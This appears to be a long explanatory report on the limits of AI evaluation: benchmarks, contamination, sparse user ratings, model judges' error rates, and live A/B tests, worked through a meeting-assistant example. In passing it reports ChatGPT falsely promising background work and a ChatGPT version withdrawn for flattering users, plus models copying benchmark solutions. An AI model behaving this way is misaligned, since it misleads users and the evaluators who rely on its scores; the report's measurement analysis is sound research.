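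Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat results by adding the companies' publicly known system prompts to the API requests. This reduced the average absolute gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the sampling settings didn't help either. They could not confirm that each company served exactly the same model through its API and its chat product, so differences between the models may explain part of the gap. Either way, the API score is a poor description of what a ChatGPT user gets.

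A model's test results can be better or worse through the API than in the chat interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which measured how chatbots respond in conversations that could feed a user's delusions, reports that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. ChatGPT-5 did so more often through the API, but the difference was smaller.

Many companies can sell access to the same open model, and its benchmark score can differ between them. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120B. The paper's table shows accuracy on the 2025 AIME ranging from 41.5% to 51.0%, but its abstract gives the largest gap as 12.5 points. Six of the services ran the model with less precise numbers, which saves computing power, and scored 9 points lower on average than the other 13. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same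 Service?* (2026) likewise concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is using.

Sometimes a developer submits a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. That put it above GPT-4o and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, but testers noticed that the model on the site was not the one Meta had released. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies as a result. LMArena is not a fixed benchmark, since visitors supply the questions, but fixed questions would not have prevented the substitution.

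### How little a clean result proves about rare failures

Suppose a version gets through 114 meetings, the size of the Webex benchmark, without once inventing a decision. Such failures could still be fairly common in live use. If they occur at a rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in 114 cases is (1 − p)¹¹⁴. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

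(1 − p)¹¹⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 0.026

The clean result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.6%, or 26,000 failures in a million uses. Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately this bound.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 114 | 2.6% | 26,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
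| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row corresponds to the size of Commey's test suites, which are "not sized to estimate production reliability". If a failure affects one summary in 1,000, there is an 89% chance that it won't appear in a test of 114 meetings.

Even these bounds are optimistic. They hold only if the cases represent live use, and running the same 114 meetings ten times does not produce 1,140 independent cases. The judge also has to detect the failures. If it misses four in five, as Dell's did with planted procedural errors, finding no failures in 114 cases would only show that the true failure rate is below about 13%.

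### Contamination and ageing

Benchmarks also lose value as they age, because developers may train new models on text that contains the questions and answers, a problem known as contamination. Contamination helped end the use of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects that OpenAI released in August 2024. For each task, a model receives a description of a problem and must change the code to pass a set of hidden tests.

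OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to test whether three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized the tasks. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

Some tests were also faulty. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. The audit covered only difficult tasks, so this percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The best score had already reached 80.9%, so many of the tasks still unsolved may have been ones that a model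 could hardly solve without having seen the answer.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions, while others accepted incomplete ones. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

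Contamination is most damaging when a team compares different models, since one model's training data may include more of the answers than another's. It matters less when the team compares two prompts for the same model. The Webex benchmark could become contaminated too, because 92 of its transcripts and their reference lists are now public.

### From a score to a capability

Benchmark authors usually want to draw conclusions about a general ability, such as reasoning, not just about their own questions. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score supports such conclusions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

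Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers in their review defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different researchers. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. These figures are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

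*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines which conclusions a benchmark can support, using the image recognition test ImageNet as an example. A model's error rate on ImageNet is a poor predictor of its error rate on other sets of images. But models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on the other sets, so ImageNet results are stronger evidence of how models will rank on those sets than of what their error rates will be.

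### Which comparisons survive

Despite these limits, the evidence on rankings suggests that a benchmark is worth building, provided that a team doesn't rely on small differences.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models forecast the effects of changes at a company. The ranking of 12 models on the benchmark closely matched their ranking on real changes, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The 95% interval is wide, from 0.50 to 0.92, and does not account for uncertainty in the benchmark scores. The same five models led both rankings, but the model ranked second on the benchmark came fifth on real changes, where several models had nearly equal scores.

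*SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 models that sort texts by subject, first on artificial library records and then on two collections of real ones, and found similar but weaker agreement between the rankings.

Wang and colleagues' results show how much the size of the gaps between systems' scores matters. On a general-knowledge test where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the rank correlation between the API and the chat interfaces was 0.11. On another test, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. The average across all nine benchmarks was 0.52.

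Rankings also depend on the measure. Zhang and colleagues compared their offline ranking of 11 code reviewers with one based on whether programmers acted on the tools' comments in live use. The two rankings agreed fairly well on precision (a correlation of 0.69) but not on the combined measure of precision and recall (−0.05). Programmers fix the issues they care about, whereas the experts behind the offline benchmark tried to list every issue, so the two recall figures measure different things. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared two benchmarks that test whether AI agents can make code run faster, and found that they disagreed on which agent was better in 9 of 28 pairings.

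For the meeting assistant, scores of 80% for B and 10% for A would be good evidence that B covers more of the listed facts and would do so again on similar meetings. They would not show that B covers 80% of the important facts in customers' meetings. A lead of one or two points over a rival product would be too small to rely on outside the benchmark.

Individual benchmark cases can be useful even when the average score is not. If B repeatedly leaves out a particular deadline that A always includes, the team has found a fault in B that it can fix before release, even if such meetings are rare in live use.

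## What live monitoring can and cannot establish

A benchmark can show that version B of the meeting assistant drops a certain kind of deadline, but the team has to look at live use to learn how many customers' meetings contain one. Live data also contain failures that nobody thought to test for, and they can show quality changing as the users, their meetings and the software change. Rao and colleagues give similar reasons for monitoring a system after release, noting that earlier tests mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use.

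Live cases seldom come with correct answers, so a team has to infer quality from ratings, users' behaviour, a model judge or a sample that people check by hand. Some of the resulting errors remain no matter how much data the team collects.

### Finding failures that nobody thought to test for

Monitoring works best when a team wants examples of failures and does not yet need to know how common they are. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes such a search at OpenAI. The search relies on the idea that people react when a chatbot serves them badly, even if they don't notice what went wrong.

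Model judges searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for those in which the user's mood worsened. Without a preset list of faults, they then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped the cases by theme.

In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, without making clear whether to delete certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The mistake became known only because the user ran the code and came back to complain of losing everything. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours.

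Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Mood can therefore help reviewers choose which conversations to read first, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common violations are. If the mood worsened in 5% of conversations, for example, those conversations would contain only about a tenth of all violations. The rest would be in conversations where users showed no displeasure, perhaps because they believed a wrong answer. Sheahan reports neither the share of conversations in which the mood worsened nor the overall rate of violations.

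OpenAI tested the judges offline, on a mix of live conversations and ones that human testers had provoked. GPT-5 detected problems better than o3, which did better than o1. The test set contained a higher share of failures than live traffic does, which makes such a test practical but also means that a smaller share of the judges' alarms would be correct in live use.

### What a few ratings can prove

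Ratings are a limited measure of user satisfaction because few people give them. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites response rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed language models.

Let r be the share of users who rate their notes, and p the share of those raters who approve. The silent users have opinions too, but the team doesn't know them. If a share q of the silent users would approve, then

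true approval = rp + (1 − r)q

The ratings contain no information about q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. True approval therefore lies between rp, if no silent user approves, and rp + 1 − r, if they all do. With r = 2%, the bounds are 0.02p and 0.02p + 0.98.

| Approval among raters | Lowest possible true approval | Highest possible true approval |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 1.38% | 99.38% |
| 81% | 1.62% | 99.62% |

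A rise from 69% to 81%, like the one in Webex, moves each bound by only 0.24 percentage points. With 20 million users and 400,000 ratings, the sampling error almost disappears, but the bounds stay 98 points apart. The bounds alone can prove that approval rose only if the lowest possible figure for June exceeds the highest possible figure for May. For a 12-point rise, that requires more than 89% of users to respond (1 ÷ 1.12).

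Survey statisticians have studied this problem for decades. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, and Manski began the formal analysis in 1989. Horowitz and Manski (1995) conclude that, except in special cases, researchers with missing answers can only find a range of possible values unless they add untestable assumptions. For ratings from 1 to M, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, give bounds on the average that are (M − 1)(1 − r) apart, where r is the share of users who give a rating. If 2% of users rate a system on a five-star scale, the average for all users could lie anywhere in a range 3.92 stars wide, out of a possible 4.

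It is implausible that true approval of the notes is 1.38%. The range is so wide because it allows for every possible value of q, the approval rate among silent users. To narrow it, a team has to justify an assumption about those users. Teams usually assume, often without saying so, that silent users are as satisfied as the raters.

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, simulated what happens when that assumption is false. They used a public dataset in which GPT-4 had graded every answer. They counted a grade of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, which gave a true satisfaction rate of 62.5%. Their simulated users rated honestly but were up to ten times as likely to respond if dissatisfied. Only 26% of the ratings were positive, 36 percentage points below the true rate.

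Dividing the conversations by topic and weighting each topic by its share of traffic reduced the error only to 26 points, because dissatisfied users were overrepresented within topics too. More elaborate models did not solve the problem either. For each topic, the company knows how many people responded and how many of them approved, but these two numbers cannot determine the three unknown ones: the true satisfaction rate and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users.

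Morandi and Viswanathan got a closer estimate by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users give a rating and that dissatisfied users are typically 2.5 times as likely to do so, with some leeway around both figures. Their estimate was 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. In 50 repetitions with different simulated response patterns, the interval always contained the true rate but was usually about 40 percentage points wide.

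The researchers argue that a company can get this outside knowledge from its own feedback data, which seems too optimistic. A company can count its thumbs-down and thumbs-up ratings, but it cannot work out the ratio of response rates from those counts without already knowing how many users are satisfied. The main simulation produced about 2.8 negative ratings for each positive one, although dissatisfied users were nearly five times as likely to respond. The assumed 7% also matches the average that the researchers built into the simulation, and a real company could not count on guessing so well.

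Transcripts may contain some information about users who leave no rating. Chen and colleagues had language models read customer-service conversations and estimate how each one went. The method tolerates inaccurate estimates, but it requires that, among customers who would give the same rating, the estimate doesn't help predict who actually rates. On real dialogues with partly simulated data, the method narrowed the range of possible averages by about 89%. The requirement would fail if customers who sounded angry were more likely to rate than equally dissatisfied customers who stayed polite. A company cannot fully check this, because it doesn't know how the silent customers would have rated.

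### Approval can rise although nobody gets better notes

Even when an approval rate is correct for the users who submit ratings, it can mislead if the mix of those users changes. Suppose that in both May and June, users with short internal meetings approve of 90% of their notes, and users with long client calls approve of 50%. The overall approval rate will still change if one group submits a larger share of the ratings in June.

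| Group | Share of raters in May | Share of raters in June | Approval in both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short internal meetings | 47.5% | 77.5% | 90% |
| Long client calls | 52.5% | 22.5% | 50% |

Overall approval is the average of the two groups, weighted by their shares:

May: 0.475 × 90% + 0.525 × 50% = 69%

June: 0.775 × 90% + 0.225 × 50% = 81%

Approval rises by 12 points although neither group is better served, and it could rise even if both were worse served. If approval fell by two points in each group in June, overall approval would still rise by 10 points, to 79%.

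The team can guard against this by reporting each group separately, or by applying May's group shares to June's figures, which brings the total back to 69%. Both methods work only for groups the team has identified. If the difference that matters is how closely people read the notes, which the team doesn't record, approval could rise in every group on its dashboard because the mix of careful and less careful readers has changed. Random assignment also balances unrecorded differences, apart from chance, but monitoring has no equivalent.

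### When users' behaviour misses a failure

Companies can observe what people do far more often than they receive ratings. In LinkedIn's job search, members can dismiss a job or apply for it, and the company tracks the ratio of dismissals to applications. Le and colleagues consider this ratio their closest engagement proxy for the relevance of results.

During one incident, a fault made the search results worse, and anyone who watched only the ratio of dismissals to applications could easily have missed it. The share of poor matches in the top ten, as graded by LinkedIn's model judge, rose by 40% in a week, while the ratio barely moved. Members may have scrolled past the bad results without dismissing them and applied for the good ones as usual.

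The 40% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 5% to 7% or from 20% to 28%. Le and colleagues also describe only one incident, and they do not report how often the judge's figure rises when nothing is wrong. The incident is good evidence that behavioural metrics can miss a real failure, but weak evidence that the judge would catch most failures.

The judge agrees fairly well with LinkedIn's experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, it scored 0.72 for job search and 0.73 for people search. The experts agreed with one another at 0.78 and 0.83.

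### How a judge's errors distort a failure rate

A model judge can examine every summary, including those of users who never give a rating. The judge's errors matter most when failures are rare.

When a judge marks summaries as bad or acceptable, its sensitivity is the share of bad summaries it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable summaries it passes. Suppose sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 97%, and 1% of 100,000 live summaries are bad. The judge flags 900 of the 1,000 bad summaries, but it also wrongly flags 3% of the 99,000 acceptable ones, or 2,970. In total it flags 3,870 summaries, or 3.87%, which is nearly four times the true failure rate, and fewer than a quarter of those it flags are bad.

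If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards. Let b be the true share of bad summaries, f the share that the judge flags, s its sensitivity and c its specificity. Then

f = s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)

b = (f + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

With the numbers above, b = (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 ÷ 0.87 = 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and adds a confidence interval.

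Small changes in specificity greatly affect the correction. In the table below, the team assumes a specificity of 97% in every row, but the true value differs in the last two. Sensitivity is 90% throughout.

| True share of bad summaries | Actual specificity | Share flagged | Team's corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 3.87% | 1.00% |
| 2% | 97% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 1% | 96% | 4.86% | 2.14% |
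| 1% | 98% | 2.88% | −0.14% |

If the judge becomes slightly stricter and its specificity falls by one point, the estimated failure rate more than doubles, even though the summaries have not changed. On a dashboard, this would look almost exactly like a real doubling of failures. If the judge becomes slightly more lenient, the estimate falls below zero. A supplier's update to the judge's model could cause either change. Changes in sensitivity matter much less here because there are so few bad summaries to miss. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the estimate would drop only to 0.89%.

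Measuring specificity precisely takes many labels. If people check 1,000 acceptable summaries and find that the judge wrongly flagged 30, the 95% margin of error on its specificity is still about one percentage point.

When failures are rare, the team may get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and counting the failures in a random sample that people have checked. Lee and colleagues derive when each approach is more precise. By their formula, the corrected estimate in this example has about four times the variance of a simple count from the same number of human labels. They also tested seven judges on pairs of chatbot answers for which people had recorded a preference. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

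The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same when the system it judges changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on two models' answers to biology questions. Judges were scored by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. One judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B.

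In the biology test, using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. A team that measures its judge's errors on version A and keeps using those figures after launching B could make the same mistake. Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting the judge's quality separately for each model.

### Correcting a judge with a small random sample

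A more dependable approach is to have people check some of the live cases that the judge scores. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for combining a few human labels with many model predictions, which would work for the meeting assistant.

1. The judge scores all of June's summaries.
2. The team draws a random sample of them, and people score that sample.
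3. The team calculates how far the human scores differ from the judge's, on average, in the sample.
4. It adds this difference to the judge's average for the remaining summaries.

Suppose people check 400 summaries and find 74% of them acceptable. The automated judge passes 80% of the same 400, six points more than people did. It passes 82% of the remaining summaries, so the corrected estimate for those is 82 − 6 = 76%.

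This is two points higher than the human figure for the sample. The judge passed fewer summaries in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests the sample happened to be slightly worse than the month as a whole. The method adjusts for the difference.

The estimate is also more precise than one from human labels alone. Suppose that, of the 400 summaries, the judge passed 40 that people rejected and rejected 16 that people passed. The 95% margin of error is then about 3.6 points, compared with 4.3 for the human labels alone. People would have to check about 560 summaries to match that precision without the judge.

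The method's confidence interval remains valid even when the judge is inaccurate, but a poor judge saves the team less work. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version in which the team chooses how much weight to give the judge. At a weight of zero, only the human labels count. Any weight fixed in advance gives an estimate without systematic error, and a well-chosen weight keeps the variance no higher than with human labels alone.

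The weight given to the judge matters a great deal when failures are rare. If 1% of summaries are bad and the judge has the error rates from the earlier example, giving it full weight triples the variance, because its false alarms outnumber the real failures. Even the best weight, about 0.23, reduces the variance by only a fifth.

People must check a random sample of the live cases being measured. Summaries that users complained about are unsuitable, because a judge may make different errors on them. An old set of labelled cases can also mislead. Lee and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of good outputs in the labelled set differs from the share in live use. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case if the judge's error rates stay the same, but Fiedler's results show that they may change. Labelling a fresh random sample in each period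 avoids both problems.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to trigger an alarm. In each round of monitoring, people label a small batch of live cases. The alarm sounds once there is enough evidence that the average error since launch exceeds the earlier level by more than a set tolerance. The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks, whereas repeating an ordinary significance test every day will eventually produce one. But because the method averages over the whole period since launch, it may be slow to detect a fault that appears after months of good performance.

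Few dashboards seem to include such calculations. A participant in workshops held by Rao and colleagues called measuring and recording the uncertainty of monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Labelling also takes subject experts' time, and it may be impossible where privacy rules keep them from reading conversations, as in Microsoft's study of office prompts.

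### Why unlabelled data are not enough

A team that wants to avoid the expense of labelling live outputs can determine their accuracy from test results and live inputs only if it assumes something about what has changed between the test and live cases. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that the team needs such an assumption even if it has complete knowledge of the test cases and the live inputs.

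Suppose the meeting assistant uses a crude rule that marks a meeting as containing a decision whenever somebody says "agreed". Half of the meetings in the test set contain a decision. The word occurs in 90% of those meetings and 30% of the others, so it occurs in 60% of all test meetings, and the rule misclassifies 20% of all test meetings. In live use, the team finds the word in only 42% of meetings. This difference has at least two possible explanations.

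- The word is as good a sign of a decision as before, and people simply say it less. In the test set, 75% of the meetings with the word and 12.5% of those without it contained a decision. If that is still true, the rule is wrong in 17.75% of live meetings.
- People use the word as they did before, but only 20% of live meetings contain a decision. The rule then misses 10% of those meetings and wrongly marks 30% of the others, so it is wrong in 26% of cases.

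The share of meetings with the word would be the same under either explanation. Collecting more live transcripts would make the 42% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the rule had improved or become worse. The team could tell the explanations apart if somebody read a small random sample of the transcripts and noted which meetings contained decisions.

A model judge can label every live case, but its labels give the correct failure rate only if the team's beliefs about the judge's errors on those cases are accurate. Unlabelled data cannot establish whether they are.

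Estimates without labels can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose a method that estimates accuracy from a model's confidence in its answers. They set a confidence threshold so that the share of test cases above it matches the model's accuracy on the test data, then use the share of live cases above it as the estimate of live accuracy. On a range of image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They acknowledge that any such method, including theirs, must fail for some kinds of change. A sudden change in the estimate is a good reason to have people review some cases, but a steady estimate does not prove that quality is steady.

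### A live signal compared with an offline benchmark

*CODEREVIEWBENCH*, by Zhang and colleagues, compares live data on AI code reviewers with an offline benchmark. The live data cover more than 500,000 pull requests from public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A tool's comment on a proposed change counts as useful if a model judge finds that the programmer dealt with the problem in a later edit or reply.

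More than half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the tool's review, which could mean that the comments were useless or that nobody had read them. The researchers therefore excluded these pull requests, along with changes submitted by bots and excess cases from any one programmer and project, which left 41% of the data. The remaining sample is very large, but it represents only programmers who visibly responded, so it has a milder version of the problem with ratings.

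Experts checked in two ways whether this signal reflects the quality of the tools. One group agreed with the judge on 85.6% of 125 decisions about whether an action matched a comment. Another group assessed 150 comments without seeing the programmers' reactions and found that 60.7% identified real problems. Tools that did better in these assessments also tended to have higher precision in the live data.

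The live ranking of 11 tools agreed fairly well with the ranking from the 50 offline pull requests on precision, but not on F1, which combines precision and recall. With so few tools, the 95% interval for the precision correlation of 0.69 runs from 0.12 to 0.94, so the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect. The live data therefore give some support to the offline ranking of which tools make worthwhile comments, but none to the ranking by F1.

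The tool Qodo ranked tenth in live use but fifth offline, because two thirds of its live data came from an old version that scored 13 points lower than the new one. Without Qodo, the correlation for precision rises to 0.78. Teams also choose their own tools, so some tools may be used on easier projects than others. The ranking stayed similar after the researchers adjusted for nine differences, including programming language and the size of the change, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded.

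Several of the authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Most work at Martian, which runs the benchmark. One works at Greptile and another at Augment, and both companies sell tools that the study evaluates. The offline benchmark also builds on data that these two companies had released. The researchers say they audited and revised the data first, and they have published the code, the offline cases and a sample of the live data, so outsiders can check part of the work.

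The live data were most useful for detecting when a tool changed. An algorithm found eight abrupt shifts in the daily F1 scores of six tools, and five coincided with updates the vendors had announced. For five of the eight shifts, the researchers also had offline results from before and after. The offline and live scores moved in the same direction in all five cases, which would happen by chance one time in 32. In four cases, the changes in the live and offline scores were within three points of each other.

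A team can therefore watch live scores for sudden changes and rerun a fixed benchmark to check them, even if the two methods disagree about which tool is best. But all five comparisons began with a shift seen in the live data, so they can't show how many real changes the monitoring missed.

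## Live experiments and offline scores checked against them

Unlike monitoring or a benchmark, a live experiment can show that version B caused a rise in approval of the meeting notes. Experiments take time and expose users to untested versions, so companies would like to predict the results from offline scores, and several have checked how accurate such predictions are.

### What random assignment adds

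A user of the meeting assistant might react differently to version A's notes than to version B's, but the team can observe only one of those reactions. When the team compares May with June, it uses May's users to estimate how June's users would have reacted to A. In an experiment, it uses June users who were randomly assigned to A. They differ from the June users who were assigned to B only by chance, and the difference usually shrinks as the groups grow.

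Suppose each group has 10,000 users, and all of them say whether they found the notes useful. In group A 70% say yes, and in group B 76% do. The 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.2 points, so the team can conclude that B raised approval by roughly 5 to 7 points among these users in this period.

Smaller differences need much larger groups. A common rule of thumb for the number of users in each group is

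n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is roughly the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. A test of this size has 80% power. In other words, if the difference is real, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Difference to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|
| Approval of 70% against 76% | about 900 |
| Approval of 70% against 71% | about 34,000 |
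| A failure that doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | about 240,000 |

In the last row, the team would expect about 24 failures in one group and 48 in the other, and it would have to recognise them all.

The table counts users whose outcome the team knows. If only 2% of users rate their notes, 34,000 ratings per group require 1.7 million users per group. People also decide whether to rate after seeing the notes, so the raters in the two groups may differ even though the groups do not. If B's longer notes put off busy people and they stop rating, approval among the remaining raters could rise. The team could count thumbs-ups per assigned user instead, but a rise in that figure might only mean that more people gave ratings.

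Search engines can compare two rankings with fewer users than an A/B test needs by interleaving them. Interleaving merges both rankings into one list for the same user and records which ranking supplied the results that the user clicks or buys. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, describe it as orders of magnitude more sensitive than an A/B test. It would not suit meeting notes, because merging two summaries would not produce one that users want to read.

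### What an experiment leaves open

An experiment measures only the outcomes the team chooses. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, judges its AI customer-service agents partly by whether customers would recommend the service. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that a team can usually raise this score by passing hard cases to human staff and leaving the easy ones to the AI. An experiment would correctly show that the change raised the score, even though the AI had become no better at helping anyone. Users in an OpenAI A/B test likewise favoured a version of ChatGPT that the company soon withdrew because it flattered them.

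Experiments also end, often after a week or two, and effects can change later. Users might enjoy longer notes at first and stop reading them by the second month. The system can change too, if it learns from its users. In a simulation from *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020), one recommender would have failed a short test because it began barely better than random choice, but it quickly caught up with the best ones once it had data on its own recommendations.

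The usual analysis assumes that one user's version does not affect another user's outcome. This assumption can easily fail for meeting notes, because a user with version B may forward the notes to a colleague with version A. The team could assign each company to a single version, but the result's precision would then depend mainly on the number of companies, which is much smaller than the number of users.

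Finally, an experiment measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the two versions. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) used simulated customers to improve Nubank's new agent for questions about bank cards. In a live A/B test, its recommendation score was 36.69 points higher than the old agent's. But the new agent also handled a broader range of requests, so the test cannot show how much of the gain came from the work with simulated customers.

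To separate the effects of two changes, such as a new model and a new prompt, a team can run four groups: one with neither change, one with only the new model, one with only the new prompt, and one with both. Each further change doubles the number of groups, which helps explain why Trip.com and Alibaba tested their changes in bundles.

### Estimating a new version from old logs

A team that has plenty of logs but can run few experiments can sometimes use what users did under the old version to estimate how a new version would have performed. This works if both versions choose from the same options and the old one chose partly at random, with known probabilities.

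Suppose the meeting assistant writes either short or long notes. The old version wrote short notes 80% of the time, and the new version would write them 20% of the time. For simplicity, assume every user gives a rating.

| | Short notes | Long notes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the old version | 80% | 20% |
| Probability under the new version | 20% | 80% |
| Logged meetings | 800 | 200 |
| Meetings whose notes users approved | 560 | 180 |
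| Weight (new probability ÷ old probability) | 0.25 | 4 |

The new version would write long notes four times as often as the old one did, so each logged meeting with long notes counts four times. Each meeting with short notes counts a quarter. The estimated approval for the new version is

(0.25 × 560 + 4 × 180) ÷ 1,000 = 86%

compared with 74% for the old version. Nobody has used the new version yet, but users have reacted to everything that it can do.

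Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. By a standard approximation, these 1,000 reweighted meetings contain about as much information as 308 meetings under the new version. If the old version had written long notes only 1% of the time, about ten logged meetings would each count 80 times, and the whole log would contain about as much information as 16 meetings. If it had never written long notes, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and no amount of logged data would help.

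Teams can cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) write that this trade-off between bias and variance limits how far such methods can scale. The methods work best for recommender systems, which choose from a catalogue of existing items. In *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, Peska (2020) describes one such estimator that its developers evaluated on 39 past A/B tests.

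A language model has far more than two options, so if version B uses a new model, almost every summary it writes will be one that version A never wrote and no user has reacted to. Even for summaries that both models could write, the weights become unmanageable because they multiply from word to word. If the new model gives each of 300 words a probability only 5% higher than the old model did, the weight of that summary is 1.05³⁰⁰, or more than two million. A few logged summaries would then determine the estimate.

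The team could train another model to predict how users would have rated the unseen summaries, but the estimate would be only as good as those predictions. Engineers at Meta instead ran the new versions on a fixed set of conversations and checked the scores against later experiments.

### Meta's test of an offline score

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these checks. Its three-step offline score is meant to predict whether a new version of a conversational assistant will raise or lower user engagement over seven days.

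1. They trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether a user would return for a new session within six hours.
2. The new and current versions each answer the same 4,832 prompts, which come from past conversations. The classifier scores the answers, and the difference between the two averages is the raw score.
3. A formula turns the raw score and three other features of the comparison into a predicted change in engagement. Li and colleagues fitted the formula to earlier experiments. They call the result the composite.

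The engineers resample the test cases 10,000 times to see how much the composite's prediction varies. They count the prediction as a call only if the resulting 95% interval lies entirely above or below zero; otherwise it counts as an abstention. A call is correct if the live experiment finds a statistically significant change in the same direction.

The study covers 489 contrasts from 27 experiments, each comparing one new version with its control. The first 286 contrasts include data that the engineers had used to develop the formula, so the high correlation between predictions and live results in that group (0.961) is weak evidence about future experiments. The engineers then applied the formula unchanged to 90 contrasts from five later experiments, and then to another 113 from eight more.

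The last 113 contrasts are the main test, for which Li and colleagues calculate F1 as

F1 = 2 × correct calls ÷ (all calls + significant live changes)

| Contrasts | Score | Calls | Significant live changes | Correct calls | Wrong-direction calls | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Raw | 72 | 68 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| All 113 | Composite | 75 | 68 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
| 35 between model tiers | Raw | 32 | 35 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
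| 35 between model tiers | Composite | 33 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| 78 within a tier | Raw | 40 | 33 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
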